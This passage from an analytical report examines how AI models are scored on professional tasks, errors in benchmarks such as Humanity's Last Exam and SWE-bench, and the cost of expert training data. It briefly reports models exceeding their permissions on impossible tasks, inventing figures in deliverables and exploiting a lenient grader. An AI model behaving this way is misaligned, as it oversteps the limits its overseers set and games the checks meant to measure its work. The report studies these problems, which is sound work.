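where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten runs make 45 possible pairs. In 21 of these both runs fail, in 3 both succeed, and in the other 21 one succeeds. At least one run therefore succeeds in 24 of 45 pairs, or 53%, and both succeed in 3 of 45, or 7%.

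If the success rate p were known and the runs were independent, the formulas would be 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With p = 30% and k = 2, they give 51% and 9%. The small difference arises because 30% is only an estimate, and squaring an estimate gives too high a result on average. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

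Repeated runs can separate models that a single-run average makes look identical:

| Model | Single run | At least one of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 3 tasks in 10 and never the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Has a 30% chance on every task | 30% | 51% | 9% |

An employer could safely give the first model the three tasks it always solves. The second model might be the better candidate for reinforcement learning, because its attempts at each task include both successes and failures to compare.

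The "at least one" figure is useful only if someone can recognize the successful run, and checking takes time. In GDPval, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time if an expert tries the model up to n times and then does the work personally if every attempt falls short:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w + (1 − w)^n × H

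GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, reviewing its output took an expert 109 minutes, and doing the task without the model took 404 minutes. If the expert lets the model try once and then does the task in the 61% of cases where the model doesn't win, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model works about 90 times as fast as the expert but saves only 11% of the time. Allowing unlimited attempts reduces the total to about 291 minutes. GPT-4o won far less often, so the total is 464 minutes with one attempt and more than 880 with unlimited attempts, both longer than the expert would take alone.

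These totals use the average win rate and assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. That is too optimistic for tasks the model never gets right, where no number of attempts would succeed. The researchers point out that it can also be too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the request after a failed attempt and review the next one faster.

### Impossible tasks, partial credit and rare disasters

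Some tasks can't be completed as written, and the right response is to report the problem. A test that awards points only for a deliverable gives that report a zero, the same as a failed attempt, and might even award points for a deliverable with an invented figure. A fairer test would deliberately include some impossible tasks and give credit for reporting that they are impossible.

Impossible tasks can also lead a model to break rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is hard or impossible. The rate was 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was testing its own products, and a rate of zero on one test does not rule out such behaviour elsewhere.

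Unnoticed impossible tasks lower the highest score a model can reach. If 10 tasks in 100 are impossible, a model that completes 45 has completed half of the possible ones. Having a second expert attempt the tasks blind is a better way to identify the impossible ones than deleting every task that no model solves, which would also remove the hardest valid tasks.

Partial credit separates near misses from attempts that got little right, but it can make a model look closer to finishing the job than it is. Muse Spark 1.1 earned 46% on the reconciliation without finding the main error, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on OSWorld 2.0 falls by nearly half when a task counts only if the model passes every checkpoint. The gap between partial credit and full success grows with the number of requirements. For example, a model that has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 24 criteria will meet all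 of them in 29% of attempts.

A score's meaning also depends on what it is a percentage of. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique and compared the improvement with the gain from a technique published by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Unlike Epoch's 65%, that figure includes no credit for tidy code or a sensible plan.

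An average can also hide a few very costly mistakes. The professional's time on a GDPval task is worth about $361. If one deliverable in 100 caused a $50,000 loss, the average loss would be $500 per task, more than that time is worth, even if the other 99 were flawless. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out such mistakes.

Small tests can't rule out catastrophic failures. After 220 tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that runs 10,000 such tasks a year would expect about 140 catastrophic failures.

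### Work that no test covers

Even a perfect score applies only to the work in the test. GDPval's public tasks cover 14% of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks in its count, and the occupations it covers are all mainly digital.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looks at 29 tests together. A language model matched each test question to the O\*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. By this standard, the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They reach 208 of 923 occupations, though an occupation counts if even one of its tasks is covered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

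Tests are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill and tasks that language models seem suited to. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. They include many lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these results, because every gap is a possible sale. Its choices also tend to make coverage look lower than it is. The list of tests is incomplete, leaves out those that leading models have already mastered, and limits the number from any one family of jobs. Most tests needed at least 25 public tasks to qualify, but Mercor exempted its own APEX tests because it can see their private questions. It acknowledges the main biases and calls the results provisional. Even if the count showed better coverage, five questions would still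 be too few to judge how well a model does a whole task.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP or from O\*NET is a mistake, because many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection suits tracking the leading models, but it can't show how AI will affect most jobs. It may also affect the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November, the same month it finished 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work.

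## Errors, disagreement and quality control

A score for professional work is reliable only if the people who wrote the task and its answer got them right. When a model's answer differs from the expert's, the model may be wrong, but there are other possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. The examples below are invented and based on the law firm's reconciliation.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
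|---|---|---|
| Expert's mistake | The accountant types $25,300 in the answer key instead of $23,500 | Correct the key and rescore every attempt |
| Faulty question | The files don't include the addendum on attorneys' fees | Add the file or drop the task |
| Faulty grader | The grader rejects "$23.5k" | Fix the grader and leave the question and key alone |
| Legitimate disagreement | Two accountants differ over whether the partners need a written explanation | Accept both answers, or state the firm's policy in the request |
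| Fraud | The accountant submits a chatbot's answer as their own | Recheck everything that person has submitted |

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, separated several of these causes. Physicists reviewed questions from six tests and recorded 308 errors. They traced 194 to the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, although their results differ by a factor of four.

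These proportions overstate how common faults are, because in four of the tests, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. In CMT-Benchmark, however, they checked all 50 questions, written by condensed matter physicists, and found faults in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. The reviewers could see the model's answers, which may have made them more willing to accept its reading of a question.

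Legitimate disagreement is harder to resolve than error because nobody has made a mistake. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), financial analysts compared automatically generated rubrics with experts' rubrics. One analyst objected that some of the generated rubrics put too much weight on inputs and intermediate calculations. Another objected that the generated rubrics for other questions didn't score each step, so they couldn't show which quarter's figure was wrong. Whoever commissions a rubric has to decide whether it should reward the result or help diagnose errors.

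### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers often check labels by having two people judge the same cases. The share of matching verdicts can mislead, because two graders who pass most work will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two accountants each grade the same 100 reconciliations and each passes 80:

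| | Second accountant passes | Second accountant fails |
|---|---|---|
| First accountant passes | 70 | 10 |
| First accountant fails | 10 | 10 |

The two accountants agree on 80 of the 100 cases. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the work and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The low figure makes sense, because the second accountant failed only half of the work that the first one failed. If each had passed 50 cases and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6.

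Correcting for chance agreement matters most when mistakes are rare. If two accountants check the same 100 reconciliations and each marks five as wrong, with only one in common, they agree on 92% of cases, but kappa is only 0.16.

High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct. Two accountants who learned the same outdated rule will agree on the wrong answer, and so will two contractors who ask the same chatbot. Software checks can have the same weakness. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that went undetected because the process that produced the reference answers and the process that checked them had the same errors.

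SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, shows how much several reviewers can miss. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500, in which engineers found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). If each original reviewer had an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. If one objection was enough to reject a problem, only about 46 faulty problems would then have got through, even if all 1,699 had been faulty. Either the reviewers tended to miss the same faults, or the later audit applied a stricter standard.

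### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used independent experts and an agent that searches scientific papers. FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

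*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the exam's makers did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. They estimate expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to make an answer disputed. Part of the gap between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how much evidence each required before counting an answer as disputed.

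The exam's makers probably concentrated the errors by keeping questions that leading models failed, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all 50 of those and 20% of the 950 sound ones. The exam would keep 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. The same thing can happen with training data, because data companies pay contractors to write requests that current models can't handle.

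At Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models made eight attempts at each question as a further check. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions to keep. For questions that needed repair, two expert teams proposed changes separately, and another expert chose between them or combined them. The reviewers found 668 questions sound as released and 1,143 in need of repair, and could not settle the other 689.

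Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the repairs don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. However, reviewers used models' answers as part of the evidence for the repairs, so they may sometimes have adopted an answer that models already favoured.

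One repair also shows that a mistake can be hard to distinguish from a disagreement. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips can produce small numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is the theoretical result. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, so a better repair might have been to specify in the question whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

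### Audits of coding and professional tests

Other audits have found similar problems in coding and professional tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports on experts' revisions to BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, inspect tasks from 168 tests. The audits' percentages of faulty tasks aren't directly comparable, because the auditors chose their samples and defined faults differently.

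| Test | Sample and method | Tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not reliably solve, with at least six engineers per problem | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, of which software flagged 286 and five engineers reviewed each of those | 34.1% |
| BixBench | 50 tasks that independent experts reviewed | 34% |
| Eight professional tests | 1,160 tasks that the AI model inspected | 38.4% |
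| 17 medical tests | 4,014 tasks that the AI model inspected | 41.5% |

A common fault is grading on a requirement that the task never mentions. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, but the description doesn't give that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In BixBench, rubrics often followed a single reference solution and penalized valid alternatives. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts are especially prone to this fault because they take important context for granted. An accountant who has worked with the law firm's addendum for years may be the least likely to notice that the request doesn't mention it.

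A model can still pass a faulty task. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, although engineers judged 34.1% of it faulty, so they passed faulty tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some faulty tasks have tests weak enough to accept incomplete work. Models can pass others by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one it recalled a name that was missing from the problem but appeared in the software's later release notes.

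The figures from Wang and colleagues are counts of suspected faults. When they compared an earlier auditing model's findings with repairs that the maintainers of one coding test had made independently, 58% of the findings closely matched a repair. The share of correct findings could be higher, because the maintainers had not repaired everything, but the result means that some of the suspected faults in professional tests are probably mistaken too.

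Experts agree with the labels in some tests much more often. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analysis when the data can't support it. In a blinded review of 60 tasks, experts confirmed 39 of the 40 "stop" labels and 16 of the 20 "continue" labels. None of the five disagreements led to a changed label.

### What wrong labels do to training

Errors in training data can change what a model learns, and the effect depends partly on whether the errors are random. Suppose a grader randomly fails 20% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. Right answers then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so training still favours right answers, but with a weaker signal.

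A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time. If the key for the reconciliation wrongly lists $25,300, every attempt with the right figure fails. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are right and one has the same swapped digits as the key. GRPO then gives the wrong attempt an advantage of +3.9 and each right one −0.26, so training makes the mistake more likely. If no attempt makes that mistake, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

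Experiments show that errors in training data or grading can harm language models. In *Shape of Thought*, adding errors to worked examples lowered performance, and Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to exploit a lenient grader. Errors do less harm when the training data identifies them. In critique fine-tuning, for example, a model improved when it learned to criticize answers, but got worse when it learned to imitate the same answers.

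None of these experiments varied the rate of mistakes in professionals' own work. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing for scores on flawed tests could reinforce wrong behaviour and penalize correct reasoning, but they did not train a model to measure the effect.

### AI-written submissions and rushed work

Data companies sell human expertise that buyers can treat as a reliable standard, so they forbid contractors from using AI. Employees of these companies said in a 凤凰网 feature that filtering out AI-written work is a constant struggle. One contractor, a retail specialist, had to write requests that a model would fail. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded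 AI-written and, if so, had it make the request sound more human.

AI-written work can be useful for training, since WorkFactory's models learned a great deal from a teacher model. But the buyer has paid for an independent human source and can't tell that it got AI-written work instead. If the contractor's chatbot has the same blind spots as the model being trained, her request may test only weaknesses that the chatbot could already identify. The feature draws on interviews with more than 30 workers but doesn't estimate how many of them use AI.

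Time pressure can also corrupt the records that companies use for quality control. Chris, a television writer in the same feature, turned off the timer while reading instructions and finished overdue tasks unpaid to appear faster. A manager who saw only his recorded hours would think the tasks took less time than they did, and might set the next deadline accordingly.

Companies screen people before they start. According to Fortune (2026), people apply to Mercor and take an AI interview about their field, which staff then review. The company hired 30,000 contractors this way in 2025. An academic writing for Defector received an offer of contract work for xAI the day after an automated Mercor interview. Katya, the content marketer in 凤凰网's feature, also had to accept a background check and monitoring software.

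A good interview can show that someone knows a subject, but not that they will do the work themselves. A background check might catch a false degree or licence. None of these accounts describes anyone inventing credentials, so they don't indicate how common that is.

### How companies check experts' work

People interviewed by Barber and Denain said recruiting experts is easier than supervising them. One founder said the main bottleneck in the business was maintaining quality while increasing output. Another said the difficulty of producing enough tasks at the required standard limited the company's revenue. A researcher at a newer AI lab said it was hard to find people to oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't "just using LLMs". These are opinions, and the founders have an interest in presenting quality as scarce, but the opinions are consistent with the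 audits' findings.

It is useful to have a second expert answer each question without seeing the first expert's answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the developers of Alice AI, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, used this check on medical and legal test questions. When the two answers differed, a third expert reviewed the case and, where necessary, changed the question or the reference answer. This can catch slips and ambiguous wording, but not cases where both experts make the same mistake, because the third expert sees only the disagreements.

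Rubrics need a different check because two experts could agree on an answer and still want different criteria. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of office work, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria. They looked for missing files, leaked answers, unnecessary restrictions and valid solutions that the rubric would reject. They recommended 3,842 changes, about one for every eight criteria, which involved editing, removing, merging or splitting criteria.

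AI models can help reviewers search for faults, but reading a model's opinion first can influence a reviewer's judgment. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers therefore studied the problem, the tests and the reference solution and formed a judgment before reading the AI system's analysis. They found faults in 249 tasks, while a separate review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found faults in 200. The difference was especially large for tests that accepted incomplete work, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

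These checks would not reliably expose fraud. Two contractors who consult the same chatbot can pass a blind comparison, and a well-written AI answer may satisfy a reviewer who looks only for errors. Companies would need evidence of how someone did the work, such as drafts or screen recordings, although the retail specialist turned monitoring off.

### A few excellent examples or many ordinary ones

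Barber and Denain's interviewees stress quality, and some experiments support them. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on human step labels was better at finding errors than one trained on more than three times as many automatic labels. In WorkFactory, switching to a better teacher helped more than adding tens of thousands of tasks.

Other experiments favour quantity. In VideoAgentTrek, training first on error-filled steps from tutorials still helped an agent that then trained on clean recordings, and OpenCUA's agents improved with more recordings. Even in Zhang and colleagues' study, the larger automatic set was slightly better than the human one for choosing among finished solutions.

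A few excellent examples therefore don't always beat many ordinary ones. Accurate labels mattered most when the model had to find mistakes, because wrong labels teach it to miss them. Volume helped most when agents needed to see many programs and situations, and they could then be trained on a clean set of recordings after the noisy one. None of these studies tested whether a buyer of expert data with a fixed budget should pay for, say, 1,000 tasks with three reviews each or a larger number with one review each.

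## What expert data costs

The choice between buying 1,000 tasks with three reviews each and buying more tasks with one review each depends on what each part of a task costs. For most expert data, the largest cost is the expert's time.

### What professionals earn

In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Most offers are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which compiles listings from dozens of platforms, gives a typical range of $35 to $150 an hour in early December and a median of $50.

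Pay also varies within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates each platform's median advertised rate. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians in four fields.

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
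| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some of the difference is because platforms hire in different countries, but the gap is also wide among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance together, the median is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, another platform. The jobs within a field probably differ too, since rating a chatbot's answers takes less skill than writing a task.

An advertised rate is a poor guide to a contractor's income. The Star reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total. That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' work at the median rate of $50 an hour.

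Some jobs pay by the task. In a May listing titled *Civil Rights Attorney*, Mercor offers $1,750 to $2,150 for building a realistic digital workspace with case notes, pleadings and email threads. That works out to about $400 an hour for a lawyer who finishes in five hours and about $100 an hour for one who needs 20.

### The cost of one task

Suppose a data company commissions another task like the law firm's reconciliation. In the table below, the hours, the rejection rate and the number of tasks that share the software are invented. The $100 rate is about midway between the highest and lowest medians for finance, and the margin is close to Mercor's.

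| Part | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request, answer and rubric | 6 hours at $100 | $600 |
| Review, including a blind solve | 3 hours at $100 | $300 |
| Rejected work | The company pays for four tasks to get three it can sell | $300 |
| Software | A $20,000 copy of a program, shared by 200 tasks | $100 |
| Supplier's margin | A third of the selling price | $650 |
| **Price to the AI developer** | | **$1,950** |
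| Computing | Five training runs at $480 each | $2,400 |

The price depends heavily on the hourly rate, falling to about $470 at $18 an hour and rising to about $3,400 at $180. Software can affect it just as much. If the 200 tasks needed a $300,000 copy of a complex product, each task's share would be $1,500, more than the experts' pay, and the price would be about $4,050.

### What developers pay for tasks and software

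Several people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a $500,000 contract would buy 250 to 2,500 tasks.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each. Suppliers often hire overseas developers to build them. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would total at least several million dollars at that price. AI developers can reuse the copies to train later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

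Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A supplier that sells a task exclusively to one developer can't sell it to the others. The buyer gets training material that its competitors lack, but its model learns no more from the task than it would if they had it too.

Large buyers also try to lower prices. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly so that competition drives costs down. OpenAI is building its own human data team, which would let it avoid paying suppliers' margins.

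### Whether cheap tasks waste computing

The $2,400 for computing comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They calculate the cost of one training run on one task as

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

and assume that a developer uses each task five times across research and production runs. The $15 was the price of output from xAI's model Grok 4 in August 2025, and the 64 attempts match DeepSeek-R1's training. The token count was a forecast. Attempts at leading developers' tasks then averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Erdil and colleagues expected a fivefold increase within a year. With 100,000 tokens, the total for five uses is $480, which is why they advised against spending much less than about $500 on a task at the time.

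Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, argues that a developer who spends $2,400 on computing for a task should not save money by buying a $100 task, because a poor task would waste the computing. It predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize would benefit if developers followed its advice.

The arithmetic does weaken the case for very cheap tasks. A $2,000 task costs 20 times as much as a $100 task, but with computing included, the totals are $4,400 and $2,500. The expensive task is therefore the better purchase if it improves the model more than 1.76 times as much. Erdil and colleagues do not show that it does, because they report no experiment that spent the same total budget on cheap tasks and on expensive ones.

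The conclusion also depends on the high computing bill. If a developer uses each task once, with 16 attempts of 100,000 tokens, the computing costs $24 and the expensive task has to help 16 times as much. The $15 price may also be too high. It is what the developer could earn by selling the same computing to customers, which is a real loss only if those customers exist. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to serve customers cost Anthropic about 60% of its revenue in 2025. At that ratio, computing that retails for $2,400 would cost the developer $1,440.

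Developers still use cheap tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. At $2,000 each, those tasks would have cost $49 million. SWE-rebench, an automated process for extracting such tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 that had working tests, which accounting files rarely have.

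Prices have reached the predicted level for at least some professional work. If Mercor keeps a third of what the client pays, its tasks for civil rights attorneys cost the client about $2,600 to $3,200 each. That is above the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews, though one listing can't show what the average task costs.

### A budget for 1,000 tasks

The table uses the interviewees' lower and higher prices for 1,000 tasks and five pieces of copied software. Some suppliers may include the software in the task price, which would lower the totals.

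| | Lower prices | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Five software copies | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Computing for five uses of each task | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| **Total** | **$2.7 million** | **$5.9 million** |
| Share spent on tasks and software | 11% | 59% |

If these prices are for non-exclusive rights, exclusive rights would raise the cost of tasks and software to $1.2 million to $1.5 million in the cheaper case and $14 million to $17.5 million in the more expensive one. Exclusivity could then cost several times as much as the computing.

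The same approach can compare one review with three. In the reconciliation example, writing a task costs $600 in expert pay and each review costs $300, so $1.5 million buys 1,000 tasks with three reviews each or about 1,667 with one. Suppose 20% of tasks start with a fault, and each reviewer independently misses 30% of faults but fixes the rest. The larger set would end up with about 100 faulty tasks and the smaller one with about five.

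Training on the larger set also costs more, about $4.0 million compared with $2.4 million. Per million dollars of pay and computing, one review produces about 285 sound tasks and three reviews produce about 255. The single review looks slightly better, but the count leaves out the harm that 100 faulty tasks can do in training. The estimate for three reviews is optimistic, because reviewers often miss the same faults.

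### Human experts or teacher models

A developer can avoid much of this expense by generating data with a teacher model. WorkFactory used models to build 112,686 office tasks that would have cost between $23 million and $225 million at the interviewees' usual prices. These savings matter only if the generated data trains a model about as well as expert data, so the two are best compared by their cost per point of improvement.

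None of the experiments that compare human-written and model-written data reports what both kinds cost. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of physicians' rubrics with model-written ones allows a rough estimate. If a physician needed half an hour to write a rubric and earned $180 an hour, rubrics for the 3,500 training conversations would cost $315,000 in pay.

The model scored 10.9 points higher with physicians' rubrics than with a judge that had no rubric, at a cost of about $29,000 per point. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points, and their only cost was computing. The physicians' rubrics therefore added 2.8 points over the model-written ones, at about $112,000 per additional point.

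Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, but someone has to supply the reference answers. If physicians write them, model-written rubrics save money only if an answer takes less time to write than a rubric. These estimates apply to one small model and one test, and the half-hour figure is a guess.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor, a supplier of expert data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that develop general AI models. These figures are from a company financial document reported by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

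Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a client pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar an expert receives. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach 56%, it would have to pay contractors a much smaller share of revenue than it does now.

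The margin has to cover the company's other expenses, so not all of it is profit. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

Mercor's dependence on a few buyers is a risk, since model developers could produce more data themselves. While raising money, the company forecast that AI startups and large companies in other industries would bring it more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share would fall below a third by 2030.

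In November, Mercor announced $750 million of funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Investors had valued it at $10 billion in October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The new valuation is about ten times its annualized revenue in June, which Foody put at more than $2 billion. Some of the $750 million went to employees who sold shares, and Mercor has not disclosed how much was left for the business.

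### Spending on data and on computing

Developers spend far more on computing than on expert data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year at that rate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

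Epoch estimates that Anthropic's computing bill grows about fourfold a year. If it grew steadily, the company would have spent about $26 billion on computing in the 12 months the plan covered. The $1 billion Anthropic discussed spending is about 4% of that. The plan left out other kinds of expert data, and Anthropic may have spent more or less than $1 billion.

*A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue that calls for a much larger effort to collect data, estimates the whole industry's sales at roughly $7 billion a year. The essay doesn't show how it reached this figure, but the largest suppliers' sales make it plausible. Mercor's annualized revenue is more than $2 billion. Handshake's has risen to nearly $1 billion, as Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, and Kourabi and Patel put Surge's at close to $1 billion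 in January.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Adding Anthropic's computing spending at its current rate brings the total to about $90 billion, so $7 billion of spending on data would equal about 8% of what the two companies spend on computing. The true share for the industry is lower because other developers also buy data and computing, though counting developers' in-house data teams would raise it. The essay forecasts that data spending will pass $100 billion a year by 2030, assuming developers come to treat data as equally important to computing.

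Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models. Their compute cost includes only each model's final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

Those experiments account for most of the spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. If Zhu and Kang's other developers fell in the same range, data cost between 30% and 70% as much as all research computing in 2024. Computing budgets have grown greatly since then.

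Zhu and Kang also estimate what human labels would have cost for two models, assuming $100 per example. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, with $500,000 of computing. Human labels would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a small database model, labels for 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. These estimates show that expert data can easily be the main expense for a company that adapts an existing model to one kind of work.

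Companies' accounts rarely list data spending separately. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on everything other than computing, according to Epoch AI. The $2.9 billion included staff pay, so the company spent less on data than on research computing, unless some data purchases were counted as computing.

### If developers paid every author

Spending on expert data does not cover the text that models learn from first, which developers mostly collected from the internet without paying its authors. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch, and argue that this pay should be the largest expense in building a language model.

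Their estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. They applied the estimate to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the result with each model's training cost, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

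The text would have cost more than the training for every model, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. For three of ten major developers, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, although producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. But the method also values repetitive or useless web pages as highly per word as a textbook, and it assigns each developer the full cost of text that people wrote for other readers and that many models can share.

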